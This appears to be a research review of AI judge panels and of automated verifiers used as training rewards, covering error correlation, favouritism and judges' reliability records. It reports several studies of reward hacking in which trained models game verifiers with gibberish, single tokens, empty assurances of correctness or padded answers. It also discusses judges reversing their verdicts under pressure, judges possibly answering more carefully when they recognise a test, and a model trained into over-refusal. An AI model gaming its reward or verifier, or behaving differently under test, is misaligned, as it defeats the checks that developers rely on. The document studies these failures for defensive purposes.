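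Real judges differ in accuracy, so weighting can still help by favoring one that is much better than the rest. Kohli reports that the established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, but that giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed 46% of it on SNLI. Weighting by raw accuracy could hardly favor one judge that strongly, since the judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, which gave them almost equal votes. Kohli also tried weights that accounted for which judges made similar errors. These closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

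Without an answer key, weighting can make a shared mistake worse. Suppose three of five judges always prefer the longer answer, and the other two are always right. The longer answer is better on 60 of 100 items, and all five agree on those. On the other 40, the three are wrong but outvote the two. If we treat the majority's answers as the key, the three score 100 out of 100 and the two score 60, although the three were actually right 60 times and the two 100 times. Li's log-odds formula then gives each of the three a weight of 4.6 and each of the two a weight of 0.4.

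Something like this may explain why Dawid and Skene's method lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI. The judges shared a bias toward labeling sentence pairs as contradictions when people did not. About half of the errors on questions that all nine judges got wrong were of this kind.

### Do judges favour their own family?

Using models from different developers hardly made the votes in Kohli's panel more independent. On MNLI, two judges from the same developer had an average error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different developers. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most alike at 0.60. Sharing a developer mattered more on RewardBench, where the difference was 0.11.

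Scarinci and colleagues found a clearer benefit from using models from different developers. Three such models, with one prompt each, were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. But the comparison was with one model used three times, and those three judges are much more alike than two different models from one company would be.

Related models can make the same mistakes without favouring each other's answers. Chang and colleagues' data contain a small test of favouritism. When Claude 3.5 Haiku joined their panel, Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose by 13 points, or about 8% more trust relative to the four original models. But Haiku's score fell by 7 points when Sonnet joined. If the two were favouring each other, both scores should have risen. The researchers also had five models each write a set of criteria for judging conservatism, and saw no sign that any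 set favoured the model that wrote it.

These results don't rule out favouritism in other models or tasks, so hiding names is still a sensible precaution. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) hid names from AI judges assessing how often models lied in negotiations. They also compared the verdicts with those of other judges and of people, which could reveal any bias that remained.

### Judges that back down

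A judge may also change its verdict if somebody objects. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to compare pairs of answers to 100 prompts. The judges almost always gave the same verdict when asked again, or when asked neutrally to reconsider. But when the researchers argued for the answer the judges had rejected, the judges reversed 49% of their verdicts. Claiming that experts disagreed worked better than giving reasons, and the judges reported high confidence even in verdicts they soon abandoned.

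In a second test, the researchers argued for one of the answers regardless of the judge's first choice. This changed 19.4% of verdicts, but the judges ended up choosing the answer the researchers had argued for no more often than after a neutral request.

A dishonest developer could still exploit this by challenging only unfavourable verdicts. If its model loses half its contests and it challenges every loss, a reversal rate of 49% would raise the model's share of wins from 50% to about 75%. The simplest defence is to bar anyone with an interest in the result from talking to the judge after the verdict. Both judges in the experiment are old models, and newer ones may reverse fewer verdicts when challenged.

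eBay's buyers gave in to sellers because a bad rating could hurt them. The AI judges gave in although nobody could do anything to them. An ordinary known-answer test would not have revealed this weakness, because it records the first verdict and stops there.

### What a record means for a model

A human rater who did well last month is usually the same person this month, but a new version of a model may behave quite differently under almost the same name. Chang and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders. Claude 3 Haiku chose whichever answer came second in 40% of pairs and whichever came first in 2%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 7% and 14%. An operator who kept correcting for the old version's bias towards the second answer would have worsened the new version's bias towards the first.

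A new version of a judge can also end up with the wrong reputation, either because the operator resets a good one that still applies or because the version inherits one it has not earned. Li and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash judged short answers about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but often gave full marks to long answers that the documents did not support. Someone who had tested both only on short answers would have thought them interchangeable.

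Newer models are not always better judges either. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied judges that rate computer code and the notes programmers write about it. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the much older judges from the original studies, such as GPT-4.

When OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering, it kept the model's name, so a judge listed under that name would have kept its reliability record. A judge's scores also depend on its instructions. When Chang and colleagues gave five models five different personalities, the personality accounted for 79% of the variation in their scores and the underlying model for 21%. The safest rule is to attach each record to an exact model version and prompt, and to start a new record when either changes.

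Starting again is much cheaper and faster for a model than for a person. At Scarinci and colleagues' prices, a thousand test questions would cost about a dollar if the operator already has the answers. A new version can be given a weight in an afternoon, while a human newcomer might need weeks. An operator that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can also keep the same version for years.

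A drawback of cheap judges is that copies are nearly free too. If 21 judges are exact copies that always make the same errors, $r$ is 1 and together they are worth one vote. Copies matter little when the operator chooses the judges, but a panel that accepted outside judges would be as exposed to fake accounts as any website.

An AI judge also earns no income, so it won't sell its account or rush through its work to earn more per hour. The members Friedman and Resnick describe deal honestly because they expect to gain from it later. Lowering an AI judge's weight limits the damage from its errors but gives it no such reason to do better. The company that made the judge may have stronger motives, especially if its own models are in the ranking.

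### Can a judge recognise a test?

A known-answer test is useful only if the evaluator treats it like ordinary work. If a model saw the question and its answer during training, the test measures memory. Xu and colleagues removed such leaked items from one of their data sets before using it. Qian and colleagues used a set of questions written after GPT-4's release so that GPT-4 could not have seen them. But the set dates from 2023 and most of their judges from 2024, so those judges may have seen it in training. Public tests go out of date like this every time a developer trains a new model.

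A model might also answer more carefully when a question looks like a test. Westwood's survey agent could already detect questions meant to expose it, and answered them as a person would. But it had been instructed to pass as human, and none of the experiments on panels checked whether judges answer more carefully when they recognise a test. Until someone checks, a good score on obvious tests is weak evidence of how well a judge does its everyday work.

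Some tests also have doubtful answer keys. He, Shan and colleagues looked at 400 notes describing code changes, each rated by six people. All six agreed on how well the note described the change in only 8.5% of cases. Researchers usually combine such ratings into one "correct" answer, and an AI judge can then seem more accurate than the people on disputed items. But when He, Shan and colleagues put a person in the judge's place for a similar set of disputed ratings, that person also seemed more accurate than the others. They had picked the items because the other people disagreed, which automatically made those people look unreliable.

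The best way to keep a judge from recognizing tests is to choose them after it has finished. An operator can take a random sample of past verdicts and ask experts to check them, as Scarinci and colleagues did with their 400 labels. The judge can't treat these items differently, because nobody has chosen them when it gives its verdict. Experts cost far more than the judges, and disputed questions need several of them, but an operator who keeps sampling will also find out when a provider has changed the model.

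## Automated verifiers used as training rewards

A panel of judges marks answers that already exist, but in reinforcement learning the marks also change the model's later answers. GRPO, a common method, has the model write several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The score can combine several verifiers. For example, an answer to a programming task might get 0.6 for passing the unit tests, up to 0.3 from a reward model and up to 0.1 from an AI judge.

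As with GPT-4o's flattery, the model being rated games the rating, and nobody has to intend it. A training run can involve millions of answers, so even a rare kind of answer that scores well by accident will probably appear. Amazon's sellers also adapted to detection, but they had to work out what Amazon was checking, while a training algorithm needs only the score. The verifier applies the same standard throughout training.

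*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. The noise mostly cancels out over many answers, but a bias favours the same kind of answer every time, so training reinforces that kind of answer.

### Why past accuracy misleads

Suppose the reward combines two verifiers that each pass or fail an answer. Verifier A judged 95% of ordinary outputs correctly and has a weight of 0.8, while verifier B judged 80% correctly and has a weight of 0.2. During training, the model learns to produce a kind of wrong answer that A always passes. When these answers make up 30% of outputs, A judges only 0.7 × 0.95, or 66.5%, of outputs correctly. But its weight is still 0.8, so each of these wrong answers receives a reward of at least 0.8.

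If each verifier is as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones, a right answer earns an average reward of 0.92 and an ordinary wrong answer earns 0.08. The trick earns 0.84, because B passes it a fifth of the time. It therefore earns more than an ordinary attempt at any question the model has less than a 90% chance of getting right.

An eBay seller's record becomes misleading when the seller changes. Verifier A's record became misleading because the model changed, while the verifier stayed the same. Its 95% accuracy was measured correctly, but on the kinds of outputs that the model now writes less often.

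*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening in mathematics. The researchers used a rule-based checker to compare answers with the answer key, and a small language model to recheck the answers it rejected. On a fixed set of answers, extra training helped the small model recognise 62% of the correct answers that the checker had wrongly rejected, up from 49%. A larger share of the answers the model passed were also correct.

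With this improved verifier as the reward, the scores jumped after about 450 training steps while GPT-4o's independent marks fell. The model had learned to submit a single symbol or long stretches of gibberish. At its best, it averaged 55.6% on mathematics tests, compared with 57.3% for a model trained with the original verifier.

Huang and colleagues then tried a range of meaningless answers on other verifiers. Two of these verifiers, general-verifier and xVerify-3B, had the same precision on fixed answers, and general-verifier recognised more of the correct ones. But general-verifier accepted some kinds of meaningless answer more than 20% of the time, while xVerify-3B accepted those in the main comparison at most about 1% of the time. xVerify-3B gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first, which leaves less text for a meaningless answer to influence.

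A verifier can be unsound even if no exploitation appears during training. The original small verifier model was also easy to fool, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the model they were training was too weak to discover how.

### Training against an AI judge

Developers often have an AI judge mark answers to open-ended questions against a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. They checked the results with three stronger judges from different companies that were not used in training. Every 25 steps, they calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge all three stronger judges rejected.

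With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of false credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the stronger judges on 83% of medical criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B had agreed on 92%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the share of false credits on medical questions stayed between 15% and 21% and did not rise.

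The false credits were mostly ordinary marking errors, such as accepting an answer that met half of a two-part criterion or giving credit for something the answer only implied. Both training judges made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many as the other.

Even the better judge could not make up for a poor rubric. The three stronger judges preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% when they judged without them. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. The trained model wrote longer answers with more false claims. Adjusting the judges' weights would not help, because the judges were applying the rubrics they were given.

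### Do several verifiers work better than one?

Developers tried combining verifiers before AI judges became common. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), earlier researchers studied groups of reward models whose scores were combined by taking the average, taking the lowest, or reducing the score when the models disagreed. Summarising that work in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) write that groups often reduced exploitation, especially if their members differed before they learned to score answers, but that errors shared by all members remained exploitable.

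Recent experiments with AI judges offer little support for averaging. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on school mathematics without an answer key. The model served as its own evaluator, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability that it would answer yes to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to fill its solutions with empty assurances that they were correct.

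They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, and accuracy still collapsed. This result is stronger than it may seem, because averaging logarithms gives a single sceptical evaluator a lot of influence. If three evaluators put the probability at 0.9 and the fourth at 0.01, the plain average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.29. The model got around this by finding assurances that most of the evaluators accepted.

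*EvoLM* (2026) compared five ways of combining five small judges. All five produced models that scored lower (66.2% to 67.7%) than the model trained with a single judge (69.3%). But the usual training judge also gave the final scores, which probably favoured the model trained on that judge alone.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had more success by ignoring some of the scores. They trained a model on medical questions with two judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and a small Gemini model. Averaging the two judges' scores produced a model that scored 0.307, compared with 0.296 when they trained with Gemini alone and 0.338 with DeepSeek alone. When they excluded the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347.

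The best version, which excluded disagreements and gave more weight to the judge with the more certain rating, scored 0.364. Weighting by certainty without excluding disagreements did slightly worse than DeepSeek alone. GPT-4o-mini graded the final test and was also one of the training judges in the version that used certainty, so part of the gain could come from learning to produce answers that it rates highly. However, training on GPT-4o-mini alone gave no such advantage. On science questions, the score rose only from 0.406 with the best single judge to 0.412.

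The example with verifiers A and B gives an idea of how much each rule can achieve. The table assumes that their errors are independent and shows the average reward for each kind of answer:

| Rule | Right answer | Ordinary wrong answer | The trick | The trick pays if the chance of a right answer is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 90% |
| Equal weights | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 63% |
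| Log-odds weights from current accuracy (0.33 and 0.67) | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 45% |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 25% |
| Weights of 0.8 and 0.2, with A repaired | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.08 | never |

Taking the lower score works best of the four rules that leave A unchanged, but it rejects 24% of right answers. With five verifiers that each pass 90% of right answers, it would reject 41%. If training produces a wrong answer that every verifier passes, that answer gets the full score under any of these rules.

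### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared mistake

Afrin and Shihab calculate how far a search can inflate a score. Suppose a developer generates $K$ answers and picks the one with the highest average score from a group of judges. If that average has an error variance of $v$ and no general tendency to score too high or too low, then under their assumptions the chosen answer's score exceeds its true quality, on average, by at most

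$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

If the standard error is one point, this is 2.1 points for the best of ten answers, 3.7 for the best of a thousand and 5.3 for the best of a million.

Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. By this formula, using all nine instead of one reduces the possible inflation by about a third, but picking the best of 3.5 million answers instead of a thousand would cancel that reduction. Training isn't the same as picking the best of $K$ answers, but it also favours answers whose scores are too high.

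*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as a group of unbiased reward models grows, training on their average approaches the best possible result. If the models share a bias, training approaches the best result according to that bias.

A bias that all the judges share doesn't show up as disagreement between them. Suppose every judge gives long answers one point too many. Their scores would be the same if long answers really were one point better and the judges were all correct. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can distinguish these cases, so detecting the bias requires outside evidence about quality.

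This limits methods that set weights automatically. *JudgePanel* (2026) adjusts the weights of several rewards during training using only statistics of those rewards. That may balance them well, but it cannot expose an error they all share. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) used outside ratings, simulated by an AI, to learn how to combine ten judges. The learned combination explained 58% of the variation in those ratings, compared with 50% for a plain average. But they tested it on fixed answers and never trained a model to raise the combined score.

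Reweighting the criteria in a rubric can make the trained model perform worse. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which a model's answers differ most. A stronger judge that was not used in training scored the resulting model at 27.0% on hard medical questions, compared with 28.2% for a model trained the ordinary way. The extra weight may have gone to the criteria that the model was learning to exploit.

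Ignoring a random half of the criteria at each step raised the score to 30.1%, and raised the score on scientific questions from 50.4% to 57.4%. With this method, a trick that satisfies one criterion earns a reward only some of the time, much as fake accounts only sometimes receive X's random requests for ratings. Each result comes from a single run, though the method also helped at most of the other model sizes and settings that Yang and colleagues tried.

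### When a verifier rejects correct answers

A verifier can also mislead training by failing good work. Good evidence about faulty unit tests comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems in which a model must fix a fault in real software and hidden tests decide whether it has succeeded. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems.

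In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In one, the solution had to include a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One description covered a single fault, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

The sample consisted of difficult problems, so 59.4% is too high an estimate for the whole set, but the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of the 500. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, were also broken. Some of these tasks had tests that were too lenient and passed incomplete fixes.

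OpenAI studied the tests as a measure of ability, but similar tests can serve as training rewards. If every answer in a GRPO group fails a faulty test, none beats the average and the model learns nothing. If one answer passes because it happens to use the name the test requires, training rewards a lucky guess. The test may also reward memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes.

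Rule-based checkers make similar mistakes in mathematics. Huang and colleagues found that these checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, often because the answer was in an unexpected format. The problem grew as models became stronger and solved questions with more complicated answers. If a checker's weight were based on how accurately it graded last year's models, it would therefore be too high, even if nobody had exploited the checker.

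A verifier can do surprising damage by wrongly rejecting a few correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A right answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Of the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, but a strict AI judge rejected 11 of those answers.

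After training, Llama refused to answer 98% of new questions about the capitals of former states that it had previously got right. When the researchers prevented it from outputting "I don't know", it still gave the correct capital for 94% of them.

To confirm the cause, the researchers took another set of verdicts and changed only the 12 about former states. Llama refused 5% of the new questions when all 12 verdicts were "correct" and 90% when all were "wrong". The 12 questions were 1.6% of the training set, so the two versions differed in accuracy by 1.6 points, and a reputation weight would have been nearly the same for both.

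A majority vote of five judges did not help, because it still rejected 10 or 11 of the same 12 answers. Wrong acceptances spread much less. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question but hardly changed its answers to others. That finding concerns individual facts, but tricks such as padding or empty assurances can work on any question.

### Measuring again during training

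An operator can correct for a misleading record by measuring the verifiers' accuracy on current outputs, but it has to discard the old results because including them delays the correction. Suppose A was right about 950 of 1,000 old outputs and 665 of 1,000 new ones. Li's formula gives A a weight of 0.68 from the new results alone, but 1.43 if the operator combines them with the old.

The new weights may also be temporary. If lowering A's weight makes the model use the trick less, A's measured accuracy will climb back towards 95%. The formula will then restore A's weight, and the trick will again raise the model's reward.

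The people who check current outputs should concentrate on high-scoring ones, since training makes those more common. Suppose the trick is new and appears in 1% of outputs, with the rest split evenly between right and wrong answers. A random sample of 100 outputs has a 63% chance of including at least one example of the trick. Among outputs that A passes and B fails, nearly 7% use the trick, so a sample of 100 will almost certainly include one. The operator should also check some outputs that both verifiers pass, because a trick that fools both will appear among those.

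A small number of known answers may be enough to prevent the collapse. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer on 10% of questions, the collapse did not occur. With 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. This resembles Appen's hidden test questions, except that it tests the model being trained as well as the evaluator. Their reward was a logarithm, so a confident "no" from the evaluator brought a very large penalty. The method may work less well with a verifier that awards only 0 or 1, because a trick that succeeds on 99% of questions would still earn a high average reward.

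An operator can also keep one verifier out of the reward and use it only to monitor progress. Yang and colleagues did this every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, GPT-4o-mini. On medical questions, the score Sonnet gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%. If Sonnet had only been stricter by a fixed amount, its score would have kept rising too. The operator can stop training at the peak, although the held-out judge may share some of the training judge's mistakes.

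The held-out verifier is a useful check because the party trying to raise the score has little influence over it, as with X's randomly requested ratings. Adding the verifier to the reward would create an incentive to exploit it too.

### Repairing the verifier

A developer can often correct a flawed verifier and keep what it does well, whereas a platform dealing with a dishonest reviewer has to reduce that person's influence or remove them. In the example, repairing A reduces the reward for the trick to that of any other wrong answer and leaves the reward for right answers at 0.92.

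*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) began with a failed training run in which a model's answers shrank to a few empty words. The AI judge accepted them even though it had the correct answer for comparison. Many other judges accepted similar replies, and majority voting did not reliably prevent these errors.

The researchers fixed the problem by adding 20,000 examples of empty openings, all marked wrong, to the 160,000 examples they used to train a verifier. The smaller of their two new verifiers passed at most about 3% of the empty replies on two sets of general questions, and it agreed with human markers about as well as the best existing verifiers did. Huang and colleagues' extra training had made their verifier easier to fool, probably because it taught the verifier to recognise more correct answers without showing it enough attempts to cheat.

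Sometimes the fix is a simple extra rule. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, training on GPT-4o-mini's scores more than doubled the length of answers. A length penalty brought answers almost back to their normal length, and the model's score rose slightly.

Faulty unit tests, such as those that require a function name the task never mentioned, also need correction, because lowering the weight of all tests would weaken the good ones. A developer can fix the faulty tests and rescore old outputs, as Appen does with its test questions, but a model already trained on the wrong scores will keep what it learned from them. The developer may have to return to a copy of the model saved before the exploitation began and retrain from there.
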